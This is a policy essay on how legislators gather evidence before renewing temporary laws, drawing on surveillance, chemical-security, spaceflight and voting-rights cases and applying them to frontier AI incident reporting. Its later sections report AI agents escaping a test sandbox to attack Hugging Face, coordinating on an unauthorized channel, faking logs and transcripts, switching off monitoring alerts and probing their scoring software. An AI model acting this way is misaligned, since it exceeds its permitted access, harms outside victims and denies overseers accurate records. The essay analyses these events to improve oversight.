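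The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, then began to report what work had stopped. It was no longer doing the roughly 160 inspections it had carried out each month, according to its web page as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). It had also stopped checking about 9,000 names a month against a terrorist database for facilities deciding whom to let near dangerous chemicals. After four months, CISA estimated that facilities had made about 36,000 such decisions without a check. Over the life of the vetting scheme, the checks had found "more than 10" people with possible ties to terrorism. CISA also estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in those four months, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*.

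These figures describe work that stopped and gaps that opened, but they don't show how much the danger rose. CISA had lost the inspections that might have helped it find out. The figures also came too late to help renew the program. The House bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and the program was still defunct two years after it lapsed.

If CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, published a list of this kind a year before its own expiry date, members of Congress would at least know what they were about to end. The list could name the audits due in the following six months and the incident reports that developers would no longer have to send. A lone senator could still object, but it would be harder to do so without giving a reason.

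### Phone records and the 54 cases

The most closely examined claim of success in any renewal debate concerned surveillance. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect the numbers, times and durations of nearly all calls handled by certain US phone companies, but not the conversations. Congress then twice postponed Section 215's expiry without amending it. The public learned of the bulk collection only in June 2013, when NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

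Within two weeks, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, defended the agency's programs in testimony broadcast by WRVO (2013), saying they had helped to prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events in more than 20 countries". The list of 54 cases covered both the phone records program and a separate program under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which collects the communications of foreigners abroad. Alexander said Section 702 had contributed to more than 90% of the cases, according to a report carried by KACU. In October, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman questioned him, he conceded that the phone records had foiled only one or perhaps two plots, according to The Washington Times (2013).

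The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, then reviewed the list with access to classified files. PCLOB (2014) found that 12 of the 54 cases involved phone records and sorted those 12 by what the records had contributed. A case could fall into more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
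| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

The most famous entry was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan about the right mixture for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, watched his home and followed him from Colorado to New York. Phone records played no part in stopping him, but they later corroborated information about an accomplice whom the FBI already knew and arrested months afterward.

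For each case, PCLOB examined whether investigators could have obtained the same result by less intrusive means, such as requesting one suspect's records. In nearly every case, they could have. PCLOB could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records changed the outcome.

The board accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be valuable even if it never supplies the clue that stops an attack. The phone database was faster than individual requests, went back five years and could trace contacts of contacts, but the board saw little sign that these advantages had produced results the government couldn't have got otherwise. Two of its five members dissented from its recommendation to end the program.

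Section 215 expired on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the authority but ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. Of the seven cases, this one has the closest match between an evaluation and the eventual law. The board doesn't deserve all the credit, since the leak had turned public opinion and a federal appeals court had ruled the program unlawful a few weeks earlier. Still, members of Congress who wanted to end bulk collection could cite people who had read the files.

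An AI regulator seeking renewal will probably present its own list, perhaps of dangerous releases that the law helped to prevent. Legislators could ask it the board's questions: which duty contributed to each case (the incident report, the audit or the safety framework), whether the developer would have found the problem anyway, and whether anyone outside the agency, with full access to the records, has checked the list.

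### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702, the program behind most of the 54 cases, came up for renewal in the spring of 2026. Congress then held a series of votes that had little to do with such questions.

- On April 17, after a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal had both failed, Congress extended the authority to April 30, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, according to Peller and Pecorin (2026), in *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*.
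- On April 30, with that bill going nowhere in the Senate, Congress bought six more weeks. The House vote was 261 to 111, and the new date was June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).
- On June 5 a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats, as the headline of CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) puts it.
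- On June 11 the House failed to pass a further extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The bill would have moved the date by less than three weeks, to July 2.

The authority expired the following day. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports several causes. The only one about the content of the law was a demand by a group of Republicans that the government get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans. Democrats refused to renew the power while Bill Pulte, President Trump's temporary choice to head the intelligence community, was in the job. Trump said after the lapse that he wouldn't approve a renewal unless an unrelated election bill went with it.

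The evidence in circulation was mostly one number: the share of the president's daily intelligence briefing that relied on Section 702. The government put it at more than 60%, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Speaker Mike Johnson put it at roughly 65%. This measures how much officials use the power, not how much they would still learn without it by getting a court order for each target or using other sources. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, did ask about that in a letter dated June 6, six days before the authority ran out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). They urged the Secretary of State to have the agencies list the targets they might lose sight of and find other ways to watch them. Such an analysis would have been more useful a year earlier.

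The sense of emergency then faded because collection continued. Under the law's transition rules, existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and in March the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection. Representative Derrick Van Orden told Roll Call that the program was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". By July the House was waiting for the Senate, which had moved on to other business.

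Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress began, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups demanded a warrant requirement. One plan was to pass the renewal through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, an article openly hostile to the idea.

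For temporary AI rules, the most useful part of this example is the transition clause, which lets some duties continue after the law expires. Drafters could require developers to report any incidents that happened before the expiry date, even after the law expires, and require auditors to finish and hand over audits already under way. The record would then be complete even if Congress renewed the law some months late. A generous clause also reduces the pressure on Congress to act, as it did here, so the clause should protect the evidence without extending every duty for a year.

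### Europe's message scanning and the reports that did not add up

The European Union's case is unusual because the temporary law permits an activity. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, but Regulation 2021/1232 made an exception that let companies such as Google and Meta voluntarily scan messages for images of child sexual abuse. The exception started in August 2021 and was to last three years while lawmakers worked on a permanent law.

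The reporting duties were good on paper. Companies had to publish yearly figures on what they had scanned, how many cases they had found and how often their software was wrong. Member states had to supply statistics on reports, victims and convictions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to use these figures to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning that its benefit justified the intrusion.

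The Commission's report was due in August 2023 and came out that December. It said the data were too poor for a definite answer, because companies had counted different things in different ways and many governments had sent incomplete figures. The Commission added that nothing suggested the scanning was disproportionate, but this finding is weak because such poor data could scarcely have revealed a disproportionate effect. Lawmakers nevertheless extended the exception a few months later, to April 3, 2026.

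An interruption in scanning gave better evidence of how many reports the scanning generates. For part of 2020 and 2021, before the exception existed, EU privacy rules covered messaging services and Facebook stopped scanning in Europe. Reports concerning the EU to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, fell by 58% in the first months. The drop is weaker evidence of how many children those reports protect, since many reports may be duplicates or produce no result.

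Procedure decided the outcome in 2026. The European Parliament rejected an extension in March, and the exception expired on April 3. Supporters then revived the proposal through what Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, called a rare procedure. On July 9, a majority of those voting opposed the extension again, but it passed because rejecting it this time required at least 360 votes, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), a Danish news report.

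The European Parliament's press release *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) shows that Parliament also narrowed the exception. It no longer covers encrypted messages, a compromise that Stan said satisfied neither side. National governments approved the result on July 23, and scanning can continue until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Scanning had lacked this legal basis for more than three months before the approval.

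The majority against renewal prevailed in March, but the same majority lost in July because the default had changed. Under an American sunset clause, a law expires unless Congress agrees to renew it, whereas in the July vote the law would be renewed unless its opponents assembled enough members to stop it. When the evidence is as thin as it was here, the side the default favors will usually win.

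The same reporting problem applies almost directly to AI. Five developers could each tell CAISI how many critical safety incidents they had, but the numbers wouldn't be comparable if one company counted every failed safeguard and another counted only actual harm. Regulators need to settle on a common reporting form before the first report is due. To put the incident counts in proportion, they also need totals such as the hours of use or internal testing each report covers.

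### Spaceflight and the safety rules that regulators may not write

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to renew temporary bans on regulation. In December 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting design or operating rules meant to protect people on board commercial spacecraft. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and it could restrict a feature that had already caused a death or serious injury. Passengers would fly at their own risk after the company told them about the dangers. Congress wanted the young industry to try out designs before officials wrote any of them into rules. The industry came to call the ban the "learning period".

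It was to last eight years. Congress has since moved the end date several times:

- In 2012, to October 2015.
- In November 2015, after a short stopgap, to October 2023.
- In May 2024, after several more stopgaps, to January 1, 2028.

If that date holds, the eight-year period will have lasted 23 years.

Companies and their allies in Congress argued that the FAA had little experience on which to base rules, because hardly anyone had flown. That was reasonable in 2012, but they could keep making the argument because progress was slow. Paying passengers began flying with the new American companies only in 2021. In October 2014 a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California and killed the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury. About a year later Congress extended the ban by eight years.

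The 2015 law at least required evidence. The FAA had to report on the industry's progress toward voluntary safety standards, and an independent organization had to assess whether industry and government were ready for a safety framework that might include regulations. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, did that assessment and in 2023 recommended that Congress let the ban expire on schedule. Congress extended the ban anyway, eventually as part of a large aviation bill.

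The June draft's preemption clause, which would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models, would work similarly. If Congress did nothing, states would regain that power, so those who wanted to keep the ban would have to get a bill through Congress. The spaceflight companies succeeded in doing this every time. A three-year preemption clause could likewise last much longer, particularly if its supporters can attach an extension to must-pass bills.

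The comparison is limited because space passengers consent to the risk and mostly endanger themselves, whereas the people harmed in an AI catastrophe would not have consented. That makes "we need more time to learn" a weaker reason for extending a ban on AI rules. It also suggests that such a ban should state at the outset what would count as having learned enough. The condition should be one that somebody can check, such as "two years of audits from every large developer", because a vague one such as "when the industry is mature" can be postponed indefinitely.

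### The Voting Rights Act and evidence for the wrong question

Congress compiled its largest record of evidence for the 2006 renewal of the Voting Rights Act. Section 5 of the act required certain states and counties with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing their voting rules. Congress passed this requirement as a temporary measure in 1965 and renewed it several times. It was due to expire again in 2007.

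The two judiciary committees held 21 hearings, heard scores of witnesses, and compiled a record of more than 15,000 pages. Between 1982 and 2006, the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 proposed voting changes as discriminatory, and states and counties had altered or withdrawn over 800 more after the department asked for further information. The House passed the 25-year renewal by 390 to 33 and the Senate by 98 to 0.

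Seven years later, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula in Section 4 that determined which places needed preclearance. The Court left Section 5 in place, but preclearance was unworkable without the formula. The formula depended on whether a place had used literacy tests or similar devices, and whether fewer than half its adults had registered or voted, in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 or 1972. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had reenacted a formula based on "40-year-old facts having no logical relation to the present day". He pointed to Mississippi, where 6.7% of eligible Black residents were registered to vote in 1965 and 76.1% in 2004, when the rate was higher than among white residents.

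The record did include a more recent study of where discrimination was happening. It found that the covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56% of the successful lawsuits under another section of the Act since 1982. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg relied on it in her dissent to argue that the old formula still covered the right places. Congress could have used such data to write a new formula, or to explain at length why the old one still worked. But a new formula would have forced members to say which of their states belonged on the list, which could have broken the coalition behind the bill. The House rejected an amendment that would have based coverage on the three most recent presidential elections.

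The two sides also disagreed about why the Justice Department had come to object to fewer proposed changes. Its objection rate fell from 14.2% in the first decade of preclearance to 0.16% in the last decade before the renewal. Roberts took this as a sign of how much conditions had improved. Ginsburg replied that officials make fewer bad proposals when they know someone will check them, and she compared dropping preclearance to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because one isn't getting wet. Both explanations may be partly right, and the percentage alone can't show how much each contributed. Similarly, if AI auditors found fewer problems each year, Congress couldn't tell from that trend alone whether the rules were no longer needed or were still preventing problems.

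The reasoning in *Shelby County* is a good guide for legislators, although the decision would have little direct legal bearing on frontier AI rules. The Court was protecting the equal standing of states, and it demands much less of Congress when a statute regulates companies. A threshold of 10^26 operations is also a coverage formula, which Congress would be basing on the models of the mid-2020s. A renewal record could contain plenty of evidence that dangerous models exist without showing that the threshold covers them. Somebody has to test the threshold separately, and Congress has to be willing to change it.

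### What seven cases cannot prove

These seven cases are a poor sample of renewals because they were chosen for being contested, well documented, and instructive in how they succeeded or failed. Congress renews many laws with little argument, as it has done with the drug user fees, and such renewals seldom lead to a Supreme Court case or an investigation. Readers cannot tell from these cases how often temporary laws lapse by accident, or how often good evidence changes a vote.

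Even in a single case, it is hard to tell whether evidence changed the outcome. A senator who cites a study may have made up her mind years before reading it. The phone records program might have ended without the oversight board's report, and publishing the Koper study earlier might not have changed the gun vote. A better test would take every federal law that came up for renewal over, say, thirty years, record what evidence Congress had about each, and compare the outcomes. The result would still be open to dispute, because people tend to study most carefully the laws they already disagree about.

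Six of the seven cases are American. Only the gun ban and the chemical program, like frontier AI rules, restricted private companies to protect the public, and none of the cases involved a technology that changes as quickly as AI. They can still show that certain failures happen, because one example is enough for that. A study can arrive after the vote, a popular program can expire without a roll-call vote, and a huge record can omit the issue on which a law is later struck down.

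## What incident reports can show

The gun ban, the chemical program and Section 702 all came up for renewal before anyone had assembled the most useful evidence. A duty to report incidents could prevent that for AI, because it creates a dated record from the day it takes effect. The record's usefulness depends largely on which events the law covers and whether developers notice them.

### Which events developers must report

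The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, and the federal FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. For two of the four, the California law requires a death or injury, but the federal bill doesn't require any harm.

| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission | Only if it leads to death or bodily injury | Always |
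| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm | Always | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception | Same as SB 53 |

California requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state only if the theft leads to an injury or death, however capable the model is. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. A California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The definition in the law's whistleblower section also covers weight theft that damages property, according to the text on FindLaw.

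The deception trigger is the only one in SB 53 that does not require harm. Its exception for tests is sensible, since developers often build tests to see whether a model will deceive them, and a report on every such test would make the serious cases hard to find. But the developer is the first to decide whether the deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and neither text explains how to judge that.

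California's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer couldn't delay it by putting off a formal conclusion. Under both, a developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to the police or a similar authority within 24 hours. None of these deadlines starts until the developer notices a possible incident.

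### What California has received so far

Developers file their reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has instructions for companies and the public to submit reports, but no count of reports received. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES may pass them to legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) noted that details that companies call trade secrets may be blacked out in those copies.

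The first aggregate figures are due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports. They will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Under the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, the office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public. The figures might therefore leave out an incident reported by its victim.

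That total could easily be zero. At a state hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. A reader who saw a zero in January couldn't tell whether no developer had a qualifying incident or some developer failed to report one.

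Some collections of incidents rely mostly on press reports instead. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has logged AI failures since 2020. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, puts its total at about 1,600 incidents and reports finding none that anyone with the power to demand answers had investigated.

The database is open to everyone and includes events that no law requires a developer to report. But most of its entries, such as deepfake scams and self-driving car crashes, are unrelated to the catastrophic risks that frontier rules address. It also depends on what reporters hear about and choose to cover. If a model escapes its test environment and does no damage, the incident won't appear unless the company or an employee tells someone. The yearly count rises when newsrooms assign more people to AI, even if the number of failures stays the same.

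### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested California's definition. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that it had detected and stopped an intrusion. On July 21 OpenAI said its own AI agents (systems that use models and software tools with little human direction) had carried out the attack.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models got out and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The models gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California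 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

On August 10 a Cal OES official told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the deception trigger applied. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, a finding that outside investigators published more than two weeks after the official testified. If faking logs counts as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, and if the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI may have been required to report it to the state.

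The FRONTIER Act would probably have required an incident report, because it covers any loss of control. In its essay, the Canary Institute interprets that as including every escape from a test environment. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an escape its staff ended within minutes doesn't qualify. The institute asks the sponsors to settle this in the bill's text.

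### What a filed report would have left out

If OpenAI had filed a report with California, it could have completed the state's form truthfully in a few sentences. The form requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require even less because it omits the plain statement, although the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more by regulation.

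The report would also have come too late to help the victim. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Congress would then have seen the incident only as part of an anonymized yearly total.

Most of what the public knows comes from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The investigators spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, and METR published the results on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

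According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the software that scored their test worked. They also found faked material in 7% of the transcripts they examined. This is a serious problem for any reporting system, because developers normally rely on such transcripts to write their reports.

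METR worked within limits that OpenAI had set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, notes that OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13. Mission Local gives a longer window, from June 26, but also reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behavior but provides little evidence about the company's.

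California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

The suit rests on California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws. It asks for court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent since the incident.

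These are allegations, and the two sides may count incidents differently. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath, which METR couldn't do. But lawsuits are slow, each side picks the evidence that helps it, and a settlement can keep the rest secret. Congress can't count on having the results by a fixed renewal date.

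### How little a short record can rule out

Three years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the rules halve the risk, and they set only a loose upper limit on how large the risk is. If the chance of a catastrophe were 63% every year, three years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). By the usual 95% standard, the record is therefore compatible with any yearly chance up to 63%.

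Almost nobody thinks the risk is that high, but anyone who thinks it is low must be relying on something other than the three quiet years. Ten quiet years would lower the limit only to about 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely to hold when models change every few months.

Lesser incidents are more common, so their counts can be more informative, but small counts still mislead. Suppose developers report ten critical safety incidents in the first year and five in the second. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss, and the chance of five or fewer in the second year would be about 15%. Reports would have to fall from ten to three before the chance of a drop at least that large was below 5%. A fall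 from 100 to 50 would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand times. This is a strong reason to collect reports of near misses as well as disasters.

There may be many incident reports to draw on. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before its work on the Hugging Face case, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

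The coin-toss calculation treats each incident as independent, but AI incidents often won't be. Seven hundred agents took part in one attack, which a company could log as one incident or as 700. If one flaw in a test environment allowed 40 escapes, fixing it could cut the yearly count by 40 without making any model safer. The records should therefore group incidents by cause, so analysts can count causes as well as events.

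### Exposure and detection

A raw count also depends on how much developers use their models. If agents had ten incidents in one million hours of work in the first year and 20 in ten million hours in the second, the count would double while the rate fell from ten to two per million hours. A developer could correctly say that its agents had become five times safer, and a critic could correctly reply that the public faced twice as many incidents, so a renewal file needs both the incident count and the hours worked.

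Regulators should also ask for separate totals of these hours for tests with safeguards removed, ordinary internal work, and public use. An agent that runs with its safety filters off, as in OpenAI's hacking test, poses a different risk from a chatbot that answers customers. A company that runs more tests of dangerous abilities, which lawmakers may want, may also have more incidents for that reason alone.

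A rise in reported incidents can also mean that reporting has improved. Suppose that actual incidents fall from 100 to 60 in a year, while the share that developers notice and report rises from 10% to 40%. The official count would rise from 10 to 24. Opponents of the law would say that it had failed, even though it may have worked well.

The opposite mistake, treating a fall in reports as evidence of safety, is more dangerous. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The Canary Institute's essay points out that escapes can stop either because developers have trained models that no longer try or because they have trained models that try only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall in both cases.

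Two checks would help estimate how many incidents go unseen. The first is a drill in which trusted staff stage fake incidents without telling the people who watch the monitors. If the monitors catch 30 out of 50, the company probably misses a good share of real ones. The second compares two independent lists of incidents. Suppose a developer's log has 60 incidents and an outside auditor finds 40, of which 20 are also in the log. The log then seems to contain about half of all incidents, which suggests a true total of about 120 (60 × 40 ÷ 20). Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everybody to find, such as those in which an agent hides its tracks.

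Changes in the law can also affect the number of reported incidents. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of a state report, and the federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send anything to California. If developers took that route, their incidents could suddenly stop appearing in California's total.

OpenAI has asked for a change in the other direction. In August it proposed that SB 53 cover models still in training or testing, and conduct that could get past an outside company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would cover the Hugging Face case but apparently leave out an agent that broke through OpenAI's own defenses and went no further, although such an escape is a useful early warning. Whenever lawmakers change a definition,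 the regulator should count one year's incidents under both versions to keep earlier and later years comparable.

### Scoring near misses as nuclear regulators do

Nuclear power has a similar problem, since serious accidents are too rare to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored near misses since 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, under its Accident Sequence Precursor program. The method has four main steps:

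1. A plant operator reports an event, such as a failed pump or an unplanned shutdown.
2. The commission's analysts take a computer model of that plant, which maps the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core, and mark the equipment that actually failed.
3. They calculate the chance that everything still working would also have failed, leading to core damage.
4. An event with a chance of at least one in a million is a "precursor". At one in a thousand it is a "significant precursor".

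In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The lining held and nobody was hurt, so a count of accidents would not have included the event. The commission estimated that it added about a 6 in 1,000 risk of core damage, which made it a significant precursor. Analysts can also add up a year's scores to get a rough index of how close the whole industry came to an accident.

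The first step would work today for frontier AI, but the third would not. The nuclear commission has decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, regulates plants whose designs change slowly, and has one clearly defined outcome to avoid. AI developers replace their models within months, and a catastrophe could happen in many ways. Nobody can confidently estimate how likely the Hugging Face attack would have been to kill 50 people if, for example, the agents had picked a hospital network instead. Analysts could defend estimates as far apart as one in a thousand and one in ten million.

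AI safeguards also tend to fail together. A broken pump at a nuclear plant usually doesn't affect the backup generator, although engineers must allow for shared causes such as floods. But an AI agent skilled enough to escape a test environment may also be skilled enough to fake its logs. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent would make a catastrophe look far less likely than it is.

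A cruder score would still be useful, because it would give Congress a ranking of incidents by severity without requiring a probability that nobody can justify. For each incident, analysts could record which safeguards failed, which held, and who stopped it. In the Hugging Face case, containment failed, OpenAI's monitoring didn't reveal the attack in time, and the victim ended it. That is much worse than an escape that the developer's monitor catches in the first minute, even if neither injures anyone. Two analysts could score each case separately and publish their disagreements.

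### Who collects reports and who investigates

Aviation separates incident reporting from accident investigation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the FAA, which regulates them. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. NASA removes names before sharing what it has learned, so pilots can report mistakes without identifying themselves to the FAA.

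The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can issue subpoenas, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. It lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, because they know the equipment, but keeps them out of its analysis. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, so companies have less reason to fight the investigation.

A confidential desk for AI incident reports would be most useful for employees, who may see near misses that their company never reports. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit an incident report in confidence, but, as the Canary Institute points out in its essay, the act omits the June draft's whistleblower protection. An engineer who reported a model's escape to the government could lose her job for it. Confidentiality would also be harder to keep than in aviation, because as few as ten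 people may have seen the event.

Protecting companies from penalties is harder to justify. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents, and the state then cited that number in its lawsuit. Other developers may decide to write less down. But OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed only 27 of those incidents, so a promise of leniency might not prompt disclosure of the rest. One compromise would waive penalties for near misses that a company reports quickly and fixes, but keep full penalties for concealment and for incidents that harm outsiders. The waiver should cover mistakes but not deliberate decisions to ignore a known danger, as in aviation.

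Incident reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. The safety board found that the FAA had ignored 13 years of monthly close calls there, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 7613*, a summary of a bill that responds to the crash. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), the text of that bill, has a section on notifying people of such encounters and analyzing the data. An AI regulator would need staff assigned to read near-miss reports and demand a response.

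The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the crash investigator. According to the Canary Institute's essay, it gives the Under Secretary no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents after an incident. METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. METR's experience at OpenAI shows that a company can narrow an investigation it has agreed to.

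The federal government has tried an investigator without legal powers before. In 2022 it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the crash investigators, to study major hacks. The board wrote a respected report on a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power and had not been established by statute. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of phone companies.

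The investigative side of the aviation model would transfer to AI better than nuclear scoring would. Serious incidents are few enough for a small team to study each one, and the facts are mostly in computer records. The team would need subpoena power, a duty on developers to preserve evidence, and logs that agents can't alter. A subpoena doesn't guarantee cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The team should therefore publish a list of the evidence it requested but didn't receive.

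### The incident data a renewal file should hold

A renewal file needs more than the yearly totals that the current proposals would produce. For each incident and near miss, it should hold:

- The dates on which it began, on which someone noticed it, and on which the developer reported it.
- Who noticed it first: the developer, the victim or somebody else.
- The legal definition it met, or came close to meeting.
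- The safeguards that failed and those that held.
- The cause, a link to other incidents with the same cause, and the date of a fix that someone outside the developer's incident team has tested.

For each developer and year, the file should also include the hours of agent activity in each setting, the results of detection drills, and a comparison of the developer's log with incidents that auditors, employees and reporters found. It should include investigators' full reports on the worst cases and any limits the company placed on the investigators. The regulator can give Congress the full file in confidence and publish a version without company names.

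The file also needs a baseline, so regulators should ask each developer for its known incidents from the two years before the law took effect and sort them under the new definitions. They could start with OpenAI's 80 or more incidents. Old records will be patchy because companies had little reason to keep them, so the baseline will probably be too low and make the first years under the law look worse by comparison.

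Finally, the reporting duty should continue after the renewal vote, so that if Congress let the other rules lapse, it could still find out whether that had been a mistake. PYMNTS reported in June on a proposal to put federal incident reporting in a separate bill, in the hope that it would pass sooner. If that bill had no expiry date, reporting would continue even if the other rules lapsed.

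## What audits can show

Incident reports depend on what developers notice and choose to write down. An auditor who goes through a company's records can find a weakness before it causes an incident, or an incident the company never reported. How much Congress learns depends on whether the law requires the auditor to check whether the company kept its promises or to judge whether those promises are good enough.

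### Passing the audit and failing the assessment

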